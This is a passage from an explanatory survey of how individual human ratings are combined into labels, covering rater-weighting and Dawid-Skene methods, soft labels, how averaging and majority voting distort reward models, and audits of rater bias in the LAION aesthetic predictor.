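Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, propose keeping everyone but giving inconsistent raters less weight. Their model is

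score = item quality + rater bias + random error

The size of the random error differs between raters. The calculation starts with each item's average score and each rater's bias. Subtracting both from a score leaves the residual, and the standard deviation of a rater's residuals measures that rater's inconsistency. The next estimate of an item's quality is an average of its bias-corrected scores, weighting each rater by one divided by the square of their inconsistency. The calculation then updates the biases and repeats until the quality estimates settle. It works even when some ratings are missing.

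In all 22 datasets that Li and colleagues tested, this method fitted the data better than plain averaging, removing bias or discarding outliers. In one dataset, a software fault had scrambled four viewers' scores. An ITU rule for outliers caught only three of these viewers, while the weighted method gave all four little influence.

The choice of method made little difference in well-controlled laboratory tests but mattered more in a crowdsourced test of 1,859 video clips, which averaged 290 votes each. When Li and colleagues recalculated the scores from a random tenth of the votes, the weighted scores changed least. This doesn't show that they were more accurate, because the clips' true quality is unknown.

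Zhu and colleagues compared four methods on 79 video clips that 26 people rated. Their method, ZREC, also uses bias and consistency, but measures bias relative to the spread of each item's ratings. The last column shows how often scores calculated from a random half of the raters fell inside the interval calculated from the full panel.

| Method | Average length of 95% interval | Half-panel scores inside it |
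|---|---|---|
| Discard outlying raters | 0.52 | 56% |
| Subtract bias | 0.50 | 91% |
| Subtract bias and weight by consistency | 0.44 | 89% |
| ZREC | 0.42 | 88% |

Discarding raters did worst on both measures. The other three methods differed little, and the shorter intervals contained slightly fewer of the half-panel scores. ZREC would need a special rule for C, because it divides by the standard deviation of an item's ratings, which is zero for C.

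ITU's television standard now recommends the weighted method for difficult conditions such as crowdsourcing, and its *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) also includes it. A revised edition of the multimedia standard went forward for approval in June 2026.

However, the method treats differences of taste as inconsistency. With all four raters in the worked dataset, C and D both stay at 3.0 because the residuals of raters 1 and 2 cancel, as do those of raters 3 and 4. With rater 4 removed, only rater 2 liked D. After one round, rater 2's weight falls from 33% to 14%, and D's score falls from 2.33 to 1.67. Further rounds give rater 1 all the weight and lower D's score to 1.22.

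Six answers are far too few for this method. Such a collapse is less likely in larger datasets, but a considered minority view can still lose influence there. Li and Bampis's original model had a separate term for content that is hard to judge, which could absorb some of the disagreement. The 2020 version left it out to make the calculation faster and more stable.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

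For categories, the best-known method of weighting raters comes from Dawid and Skene. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. It estimates the correct labels and the raters' error rates together:

1. Use the majority vote as each item's provisional label. Count a tied item as half one label and half the other.
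2. For each rater, calculate how often they gave each rating to items with each provisional label. The result is the rater's error table, also known as a confusion matrix.
3. For each possible label of an item, multiply the label's overall share by the probability, from the error tables, of each rating the item received. Divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Use these probabilities as the new provisional labels, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until they stop changing.

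In this example, a good answer is a 4 or a 5. Answers A and B start as good, C, E and F as not good, and D as half good and half not good. The first error tables are below.

| Rater | Calls good answers good | Calls other answers good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 14% |
| 3 | 80% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 14% |

Raters 2 and 4 called D good, and raters 1 and 3 did not. Good answers have a provisional share of 2.5 / 6, or 0.417, so the two products for D are

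good: 0.417 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0100

not good: 0.583 × 1 × 0.143 × 1 × 0.143 = 0.0119

The probability that D is good is therefore 0.0100 / 0.0219, or 46%. In the next rounds it falls to 38%, 24%, 9% and then below 1%, so a label that started as a tie ends as almost certainly not good. In the algorithm's final error tables, raters 1 and 3 make no errors, while raters 2 and 4 each call a quarter of the answers that are not good "good".

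D's own ratings don't favour either side. The tie broke because rater 4 looked less accurate, as the only one to give B less than a 4. If rater 4 had given B a 4 instead of a 3, the same calculation would have labelled D good, and raters 1 and 3 would have appeared wrong.

The algorithm behaves this way because it assumes that each item has one true label and that raters' errors are independent given that label. It therefore counts two raters who share a taste as two separate pieces of evidence. A minority with a consistent view repeatedly disagrees with the provisional labels, so the algorithm estimates that its members are inaccurate and gives their ratings less weight when it updates the labels.

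These assumptions are reasonable when raters apply a common rule and differ mainly in skill. Once the error tables are known, the method amounts to a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains. It can also use ratings from someone who is reliably wrong, such as a rater who always reverses two labels.

The tables need a lot of data. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the method treats the points on a scale as unrelated categories, so a K-point scale requires estimating K × (K − 1) values per rater. On a five-point scale, that is 20 values per rater, or 80 for the worked dataset, which has only 24 ratings.

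*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) describes variants that reduce this burden by starting from prior expectations about the error tables, giving similar raters a shared table, or replacing the table with a single accuracy figure. Researchers can also anchor the estimates with labels they trust. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two language models and used 400 human labels to set the starting error tables. Errors were strongly correlated among Kohli's nine LLM judges, so it is doubtful that such models err independently.

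### Separate answers for groups

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) replaces the single true label with a true label for each group of raters. In its model, a rater either gives their group's answer or "spams", which includes honest mistakes as well as careless clicking. Each rater has their own probability of spamming and their own pattern of answers when they do. Fitting the model means finding the group answers and spamming rates that best explain all the ratings.

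Suppose raters 1 and 3 belong to one group and raters 2 and 4 to another. NUTMEG could then label D as not good for the first group and good for the second, without treating any rater as spamming. But if the designer had grouped rater 1 with rater 2 and rater 3 with rater 4, both groups would be split on D. Because the model allows only one answer per group, it would have to treat one rater in each as spamming.

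Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. They created 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels and five ratings each. They varied how many items divided the groups and how often raters spammed.

Majority vote, Dawid and Skene's algorithm and three related methods recovered the majority's answers well, but they recovered the minority's answers less well as the groups disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers, although it was less accurate for the minority. Its estimates of raters' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes each item has only one true label.

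Small groups need many more ratings. Five ratings per item were enough to infer the minority's answers with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of the raters, but even 15 were not enough when it made up 10%. Recruiting more people from the small group would be cheaper than enlarging every panel. NUTMEG also overestimated the share of divisive items when few items were divisive, so its output alone is weak evidence that a rare split is real.

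The simulation favours NUTMEG because it generates ratings the way the model assumes, with everyone in a group sharing one opinion. On real ratings, with groups based on gender, age, race or education, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels matched each group's politeness ratings better than classifiers trained on other labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that opinions about offensiveness did not vary by group.

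Users of NUTMEG must therefore decide which groups matter before running it. Ivey and colleagues suggest that clusters of raters who answer alike could serve as groups, but they did not test this. Such clusters would need checking on new items, since grouping raters by their ratings inflates the agreement within each group.

### Soft labels

A soft label needs no groups and no single true answer. It records the share of raters who gave each answer.

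| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The mean can be calculated from these shares, but the shares can't be recovered from the mean. A model trained on means would get the same target for C and D.

The probabilities from Dawid and Skene's algorithm look similar to the shares, but they estimate how likely each label is to be the single true one. The algorithm therefore gave D less than a 1% chance of being good, even though half the raters called it good. They are not a substitute for the shares when the aim is to represent opinion.

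Soft labels from small panels are imprecise. Bazaid and Zubiaga had three people label each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments as sexist or not, so the share who called a comment sexist could only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1. Even C's unanimous label is uncertain. If only 47% of all potential raters would give C a 3, four random raters would all give it a 3 about 5% of the time. Designers can add a small amount to every count before calculating the shares, so that an answer nobody gave doesn't get a probability of zero.

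A soft label also includes raters' mistakes, so designers should first deal with careless raters. They should identify these raters through attention checks and repeated items, not through disagreement with the panel.

### What a dataset should release

Readers can calculate every label in this section from the individual ratings, but they can't calculate the other labels from the means alone. Even so, only two of the six Arabic datasets on sexism and misogyny that Bazaid and Zubiaga compare keep individual labels, and one of those is their own. Another dataset leaves out every comment on which its three annotators disagreed.

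Soft labels are not enough, because they don't show who gave which rating. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's data, one Moroccan annotator labeled 33% of the comments sexist and a second labeled 55%, although all the annotators did well on gold questions. Without rater identifiers, nobody could see that difference, correct for it, or train a model to predict individual raters' ratings.

A useful release has one row per rating, with:

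- the item, the rating and a random code for the rater
- the time, the session and the item's position in it
- the version of the question and instructions
- markers for gold questions, repeats and ratings that the designer excluded, with the reason
- relevant group information, if raters agreed to share it

Repeat ratings should stay in the file because they show how consistent each rater is. ITU's standard also asks laboratories to report the original scores beside the adjusted ones whenever they remove an observer.

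Detailed rows can identify people, especially if a group is small or the timestamps are exact. Designers can replace platform account names with random codes, give times relative to the start of the session, and use broad age bands. If some group information is still too sensitive, they can share it only with researchers who agree to protect it.

### Which method suits which purpose

The plain mean or majority vote is worth calculating even when the designer plans to use a more elaborate method. Items whose labels differ a lot between the two methods are the ones to read before trusting either result.

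| Purpose | Suggested method |
|---|---|
| Average opinion, with the same raters for every item | Plain mean, with the standard deviation |
| Average opinion, with different raters for each item | Subtract bias estimated from shared items, repeating until the scores settle, then take the mean |
| Average quality in a large crowdsourced speech or video test | Weight raters by consistency, and check whether those with low weights are careless or share a minority view |
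| A quality level that most users will accept | A low percentile, such as the 25th |
| Categories under a common rule, with few ratings per rater | Majority vote, with an expert to settle ties |
| Categories under a common rule, with many ratings per rater and unequal skill | Dawid and Skene's algorithm, checked against some trusted labels |
| The views of known groups | A separate label for each group, or NUTMEG if careless ratings are common and each group has enough raters |
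| The range of opinion on each item | Soft labels from a large panel |

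## What models learn from averaged labels

Most models that predict quality give each item a single score, which can't show that raters were divided, so releasing every rating does not guarantee that a model will learn from rater disagreement. Reward models trained on preferences have the same limitation, and majority voting makes it worse by making narrow preferences look strong.

### Why C and D get the same score

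Developers usually train a rating predictor to minimise squared error, the squared distance between its score and the label. Let r be the model's score for an item, y one rater's rating and m the mean of the item's k ratings. Then

sum of (y − r)² = k × (m − r)² + sum of (y − m)²

The last term doesn't contain r, so the model can't change it. The rest is smallest when r equals m. The table shows the total squared error for the two answers with a mean of 3.

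| Model's score | Answer C (3, 3, 3, 3) | Answer D (1, 5, 1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 |

D's error is always 16 higher than C's, but both errors change by the same amount when the score changes. Training therefore pushes both scores towards 3 equally, whether the developer supplies the mean or all four ratings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove more generally in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises squared error learns each item's average rating over everyone who might rate it.

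Training on individual ratings gives more weight to items with more ratings. The result also depends on using squared error. If training minimised absolute distance instead, the best score would be a median, and any score for D from 1 to 5 would give the same total error of 8.

Averaged ratings are a reasonable training target when the aim is to predict average opinion. But training a chatbot to maximise the average rating would not favour C over D, even though half the raters found D useless.

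### How voting manufactures confidence

Reward models often learn from comparisons instead of scores. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

If 60% of people prefer A and the model trains on their individual choices, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41.

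Now suppose the developer has five people judge each of many similar pairs and keeps only the majority's choice. The majority will choose A for 68% of the pairs. A model trained on these majority choices learns a gap of ln(0.683 / 0.317) = 0.77, although nobody's opinion has changed.

| Raters per vote | Votes won by A | Gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 |
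| 11 | 75% | 1.12 |
| 25 | 85% | 1.70 |

With majority voting, a larger panel identifies the majority's choice more reliably but makes the model less accurate about how many people share that choice. This happens whether the minority have different tastes or made mistakes. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) similarly compares two estimates of a logistic model, one from majority votes and one from every label. It assumes that all the labellers share one underlying standard, so it treats their disagreement as chance.

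The size of the gap affects the chatbot's later training. The standard method penalises the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. Under this penalty, the optimal chatbot multiplies its original odds of giving A instead of B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If both answers were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.41 makes the odds about 58 to 1, and a gap of 0.77 makes them about 2,100 to 1. Even without voting, a 60–40 split can produce a chatbot that gives A 98% of the time.

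For a matter of taste, the relevant figure is the share of people who hold each view, and a model trained only on majority-vote labels overestimates the majority's share. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) appears to find the opposite. Across 39 datasets of human labels, majority vote was underconfident, while methods such as Dawid and Skene's algorithm were overconfident. But that study concerns the chance that a label is correct, which a vote share can easily understate. If raters are independently right 70% of the time and four out of five choose the same one of two labels, that label has a 93% chance of being correct, compared with its 80% vote share.

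### When the preferred answer has the lower average benefit

Comparisons show which answer people prefer, but not by how much. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A and nothing from answer B, while the other 40% gain 3 units from B and nothing from A. A wins the vote and gets the higher Bradley-Terry score, but its average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, while B's is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

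*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss by dividing the best achievable average benefit by the trained model's average benefit. A chatbot that always gave A would have a distortion of 1.2 / 0.6 = 2.

This example assumes that people always choose the answer that benefits them more. In practice, they may waver when the difference is small. If each person instead followed a Bradley-Terry model based on their own benefits, the 60% would choose A only 73% of the time, and the 40% would choose A 5% of the time. A would then win 46% of comparisons, so B would correctly come out ahead. Inconsistency can therefore indicate how strongly people feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* also assumes probabilistic choices, and derives much less pessimistic bounds than are possible when people choose deterministically.

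Ratings can record strength of feeling directly. A model trained to minimize squared error on the benefits in the example would score B higher. However, two people who both give an answer a 5 may not benefit equally, and a five-point scale limits how strongly anyone can object.

A single set of scores may also fail to fit a mixed population, even if the Bradley-Terry model describes each person perfectly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes this point in general terms. Suppose half of all raters see a gap of 3 between A and B and between B and C, while the other half see no difference among the three. A then beats B 73% of the time, as B does C, and A beats C 75% of the time. Scores that fit the first two results would predict that A beats C 88% of the time.

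### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the model. One example is the rater's identity, which most reward models don't receive along with the question and answer. The day of the week and the wording of the instructions can also be hidden context.

Their main result is that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks items by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average chance of beating each of the others. The result holds when there is plenty of data and every pair of items is equally likely to be compared. The table applies the rule to the worked dataset, counting a higher score as a win and a tie as half a win for each item.

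| Answer | Mean rating | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 85% |
| B | 4.0 | 70% |
| C | 3.0 | 50% |
| D | 3.0 | 58% |
| E | 2.0 | 28% |
| F | 1.5 | 10% |

C and D have the same mean, and two of the four raters prefer C while the other two prefer D. But a model trained on all the comparisons would rank D above C, because raters 2 and 4 put D above everything else, and raters 1 and 3 tie it with one or two other poor answers, which count as half-wins.

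Being divisive can also lower an item's rank. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's benefit equals the option's number. From 0.8 up, half the people get twice the number and the other half get nothing, so the average benefit still equals the number. By Borda count, the option at 0.9 ties with the one at 0.4, because half the people put it at or near the bottom. The scores their reward model learned closely followed the Borda count rather than the average benefits.

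The two rankings match if the differences between people are random and have the same distribution for every item. In that case, Bradley-Terry training puts items in order of average benefit. Divisive items break this condition because people differ more about them than about other items.

More data can't solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone. In the earlier example, suppose the 40% gained 0.3 from B instead of 3. If people always chose the answer that benefited them more, every choice would stay the same, but A would have the higher average benefit.

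The paper gives the example of an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. After training on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly but could harm poorer students a great deal. The paper also warns that giving extreme preferences their full weight could mean catering to the people with the most extreme views. It adds that Borda count can reward strategic voting, so raters who understood the system could misreport their preferences to influence the model.

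Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied hidden context in real data. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, combines comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful answer with others in which they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

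| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Matches raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model's input did not indicate which question the raters had answered, so the model learned a compromise. This hidden context came from the dataset's design, and the labels could have conflicted in the same way even if the raters had identical tastes.

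### Why people disagree about chatbot answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement in two datasets of chatbot comparisons, most of them based on requests from real users. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers, four people judged each pair and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, each rater scored the two answers separately. The researchers treated a one-point difference between a rater's scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They obtained the individual ratings from the datasets' creators, including those for the HelpSteer2 pairs missing from the public version.

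Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divisive if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the judgements were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs were divisive in MultiPref (weighted kappa 0.268) and 24% in HelpSteer2 (0.389).

To find out why, the researchers read samples of divisive pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes.

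| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request, with answers that interpret it differently | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the chatbot is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
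| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. These results suggest people differ a good deal in how much detail they want, although reward models have a reputation for favouring long answers. For one MultiPref question, about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, raters were split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

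Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because they inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers and agreed only moderately on what those causes were (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). They could have attributed a disagreement to a difference in length when one annotator had clicked the wrong button.

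### Reward gaps on divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 new pairs per dataset. One HelpSteer2 model was trained to predict aggregated ratings by minimizing squared error. The table shows the average gap between its scores for the two answers in a pair.

| HelpSteer2 pairs | Average gap |
|---|---|
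| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Divisive, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| All divisive pairs | 1.22 |
| Most raters called the pair a tie | 0.86 |

The researchers describe the gaps on divisive pairs as similar to those on pairs with an agreed preference. That is fair for the most sharply divided pairs, where people felt strongly on both sides and the model's average gap was 85% as large. For divisive pairs as a whole, the gap was about halfway between those for agreed ties and agreed preferences.

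Training on every individual label reduced the gaps without solving the problem. For the squared-error model, the average gap fell from 1.57 to 0.68 on agreed preferences and from 0.86 to 0.34 on agreed ties. The derivation above, in which means and individual ratings lead to the same scores, doesn't apply here because Zhang and colleagues describe the aggregated labels as majority votes. Majority votes can exaggerate small differences. If three raters give one answer 4, 4 and 3 and another 3, 3 and 4, the means differ by 0.33 but the majority ratings differ by a full point.

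The Bradley-Terry models also became less confident when they trained on every label. On agreed MultiPref preferences, the average probability they gave to the answer they favoured fell from 0.79 to 0.67, the direction the voting calculation predicts. Two larger public reward models gave one answer a clearly higher probability even when most people saw no difference. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.76 on agreed ties, compared with 0.84 on agreed preferences.

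Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap signals that a pair is divisive. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a test ranks a random divisive pair above a random non-divisive one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The single-score models scored only 0.40 to 0.49, partly because a small gap can also mean that everyone finds the answers equally good. Reward models that predict a distribution of scores did better.

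These experiments tested only the reward model. They show that a chatbot trained with it would receive a clear reward for taking one side of a divisive question, but they don't measure how much this training would change its answers.

### Refusals and clarifying questions

LLM judges treat divisive pairs similarly. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the instructions from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, and recorded how often it chose a winner rather than a tie.

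| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| All divisive pairs | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Most divisive pairs | 76.0% | 65.0% |

When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should have complied with a request or refused it, the judge chose the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. The rest were ties. When both answers refused, refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of comparisons with refusals that did not, and those that suggested another solution won 74%. Refusals that plainly stated the chatbot could not comply won only 22%.

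For requests that were too vague to answer directly, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked the user what they meant. Both approaches are sensible, but a chatbot built to ask for clarification would get a lower score.

This affects existing benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 prompts in WildBench, a test based on real conversations, that were most likely to divide people. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred compliance. In six others, a chatbot asked for clarification, and it lost five times. These numbers are small, newer judges may behave differently, and some of the judge's preferences may match those of most people. But a company might reasonably decide that its chatbot should refuse whenever a substantial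 minority would consider an answer unsafe, and this kind of test would penalise the chatbot for following that policy.

Majority labels can also hide differences between models in ordinary classification tests. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that models trained or prompted to detect sexism in Arabic comments made more errors on comments that annotators disagreed on. When two of three annotators call a comment sexist, a model that agrees with the third counts as wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller models trained on the comments had fairly close overall scores but made opposite kinds of error. GPT-5.6 Terra often flagged religious advice about modesty and neutral debate about gender roles as sexist, whereas the smaller models missed implicit sexism. A moderator who chooses a model by its overall score could end up with either problem.

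### Whose taste the LAION predictor learned

A label can misrepresent opinion because it is an average, but also because the raters differ from the people affected by the result. Taylor and colleagues show the second problem in their audit of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which was trained on three collections of ratings.

| | Competition photographs (AVA) | AI-generated images | Logo collection |
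|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Raters | Members of an English-language photography website | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings of AI-generated images. The dataset's documentation warns that its raters were mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts, probably from the United States and Europe, who liked fantasy and "nerdy" subjects.

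The scores also had different meanings. Members of the photography website judged how well a picture suited a contest's theme, and pictures in contests with unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to score lower. The volunteers rated images without reference to a theme. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, nevertheless combined all three collections and said he had weighted them according to his own taste.

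Researchers often treat a predicted score of 6.5 as the mark of a high-quality image. About 625,000 of the 1.2 billion images in the LAION-Aesthetics dataset reach it. Images are more likely to reach it than chance would predict if their captions mention women, Hindus, Buddhists or Christians, and less likely if their captions mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims. These results are based on captions, which may leave out much of what a picture shows.

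Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on two art collections. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 scored at least 6.5, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. None of the 177 came from the museum's African, Islamic, Egyptian or Oceanian collections. In WikiArt, an online collection of mostly Western art, the predictor favoured realistic city scenes, landscapes and portraits. There, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, scored at least 6.5, but only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí did.

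The median score for European sculpture and decorative arts (4.72) was nearly the same as for the department that covers Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas (4.71), so the museum results don't simply show a preference for European art. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that much of the difference between departments may come from a preference for flat pictures over photographs of objects. Such a preference would still exclude a great deal of non-Western art from a training set.

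### Changing one thing in the same picture

Comparing different pictures makes it hard to know which feature affected the score. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (August 2026), Xu changed only the lightness of the skin in each picture. Xu tested the LAION predictor and three other image scorers on seven versions each of 210 photographs of real faces and 54 AI-generated faces.

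On generated faces, the LAION predictor gave higher scores to versions with darker skin. On real faces, it usually scored the original above both the lighter and darker versions Xu made. The lighter versions scored slightly higher than the darker ones, but the gap was less than a sixth as large as on generated faces. Changing the lightness of the area outside the skin lowered the score by a similar amount, so the predictor seems to have reacted mainly to the editing itself.

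Xu sees this as support for Taylor and colleagues' view that the predictor measures photorealism. The two findings are compatible, but a penalty for altering a photograph differs from a preference for realistic paintings. Xu's test also did not cover captions, gender or the ranking of art from different cultures, and changing skin lightness does not turn a picture of a person of one race into a picture of someone of another. Most importantly, an audit using only generated faces would have reported a strong preference for darker skin that did not carry over to photographs.

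Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a new aesthetic predictor that the company used to filter and sample training images for its image generator. On a benchmark of about 1,000 images, the LAION predictor's ranking had a correlation of 0.29 with human annotators, compared with 0.74 for Baidu's model. The annotators had professional backgrounds in art, design or photography and had passed a test of their aesthetic judgement. Baidu trained its predictor on labels collected in the same way. The higher correlation therefore shows that the new model matches these annotators well, but not that it matches the public.

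### Separating averaging from an unrepresentative pool

To see how the two problems differ, suppose half the public would give Answer D a 5 and half would give it a 1, but 80% of a company's raters belong to the half that dislikes it.

| Label | Representative pool | Company's pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Share of each rating | 50% 1s, 50% 5s | 80% 1s, 20% 5s |

Recruiting a representative pool corrects the mean, but the averaged label still describes an opinion that nobody holds. Recording the share of raters who gave each rating shows the disagreement, but the pool must also be representative for those shares to be right, and the company's is not. The college admissions example could have both problems. If the chatbot's customers are richer than students in general, a more representative pool would help. But if low-income students are a minority of all students, the majority's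 ratings could still outweigh theirs in the average.

The LAION predictor's training data also has both problems. Most of the AI-generated images and logos have only one rating, so averaging removed no disagreement there, and the main concern is the narrow pool of raters. The competition photographs have about 210 ratings each, so averaging did discard information about how much people disagreed, and those voters were a narrow group too. An audit of the finished predictor can't show how much each problem contributed to its preferences.

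*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) replaces convenience samples of raters with panels that meet demographic quotas, or weights raters to similar effect. But better quotas would not change the 60–40 example, because its figures already describe the whole population.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, come closest to testing both problems. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender, with an average of 3.1 raters per answer. They trained seven language models on the ratings using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In one experiment they varied how they combined the toxicity ratings and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became.

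| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Mean, rounded to the nearest category | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

In another experiment, they kept every rating but varied which group's ratings they trained the models on. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on ratings from liberals instead of conservatives raised a score for emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on ratings from White instead of Black participants raised it by 0.046.

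The experiments don't establish that the method of combining ratings matters more than the choice of raters, because the amount of training data probably changed along with the method. The dataset had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, and raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so the full-agreement rule would have left only about 260 answers. Rounded means performed almost as well as keeping every rating, so the often-quoted 53% advantage of keeping disagreement applies only to the comparison with majority voting.

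Ali and colleagues also relied on another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the trained models' answers. It agreed with human experts on 85% of a small sample. But even a much lower toxicity score from this one judge wouldn't show whether a chatbot serves the different groups of raters better, because its answers could still reflect only one group's idea of what is toxic.

No published study appears to have separated the harm caused by averaging from the harm caused by an unrepresentative pool of raters. To do so, researchers would need to have a narrow pool and a representative one rate the same items, combine each pool's ratings in at least two ways, train models on equal amounts of data, and ask members of every group to judge the results. The competition photographs allow a simpler partial test. Researchers could train one aesthetic predictor on each photograph's average vote and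 another on its full distribution of votes, then compare which pictures each selects. Because the voters would be the same, any consistent difference would come from how the votes were combined.

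## Training and testing with the disagreement kept

A single score can't show that raters were split, so the alternatives replace it with several numbers. The table shows what each kind of model would output for C and D if it fitted the worked dataset perfectly.

| Output | Data it needs | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single score | One label per item | 3 | 3 |
| The share of each rating | Individual ratings, ideally several per item | 100% 3s | 50% 1s, 50% 5s |
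| One score per rater | Rater codes and many ratings from each rater | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 5, 1, 5 |
| One score per cluster of raters | Rater codes and items that raters have in common | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A mean and a standard deviation | Individual ratings or comparisons | 3 and 0 | 3 and 2 |

### Training on soft labels

The smallest change is to train the model to predict an item's soft label instead of its mean. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which adds up over the points on the scale:

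loss = −Σ q × ln(p)

Here q is the share of raters who gave a rating and p is the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose a model assigns 98% to a rating of 3 and 0.5% to each other rating. Its loss is 0.02 for C but 5.3 for D. A model that gives D an even chance of a 1 or a 5 has a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible when raters are evenly split between two ratings.

Training on the individual ratings has the same effect as training on soft labels, because the losses for an item's k ratings add up to k times the loss for its soft label. Some items can have only one rating if the dataset contains enough similar items for the model to learn how opinions about them vary.

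Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, cite earlier work in which models trained on soft labels outperformed models trained on majority labels. They also tested prompting, which takes fewer resources than training, by asking four small open language models to predict the range of opinion on hateful, offensive or abusive messages. The models could produce several perspectives when given only instructions, but they often missed the full range of human judgements when the prompt also included a few labelled examples.

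### One output per rater

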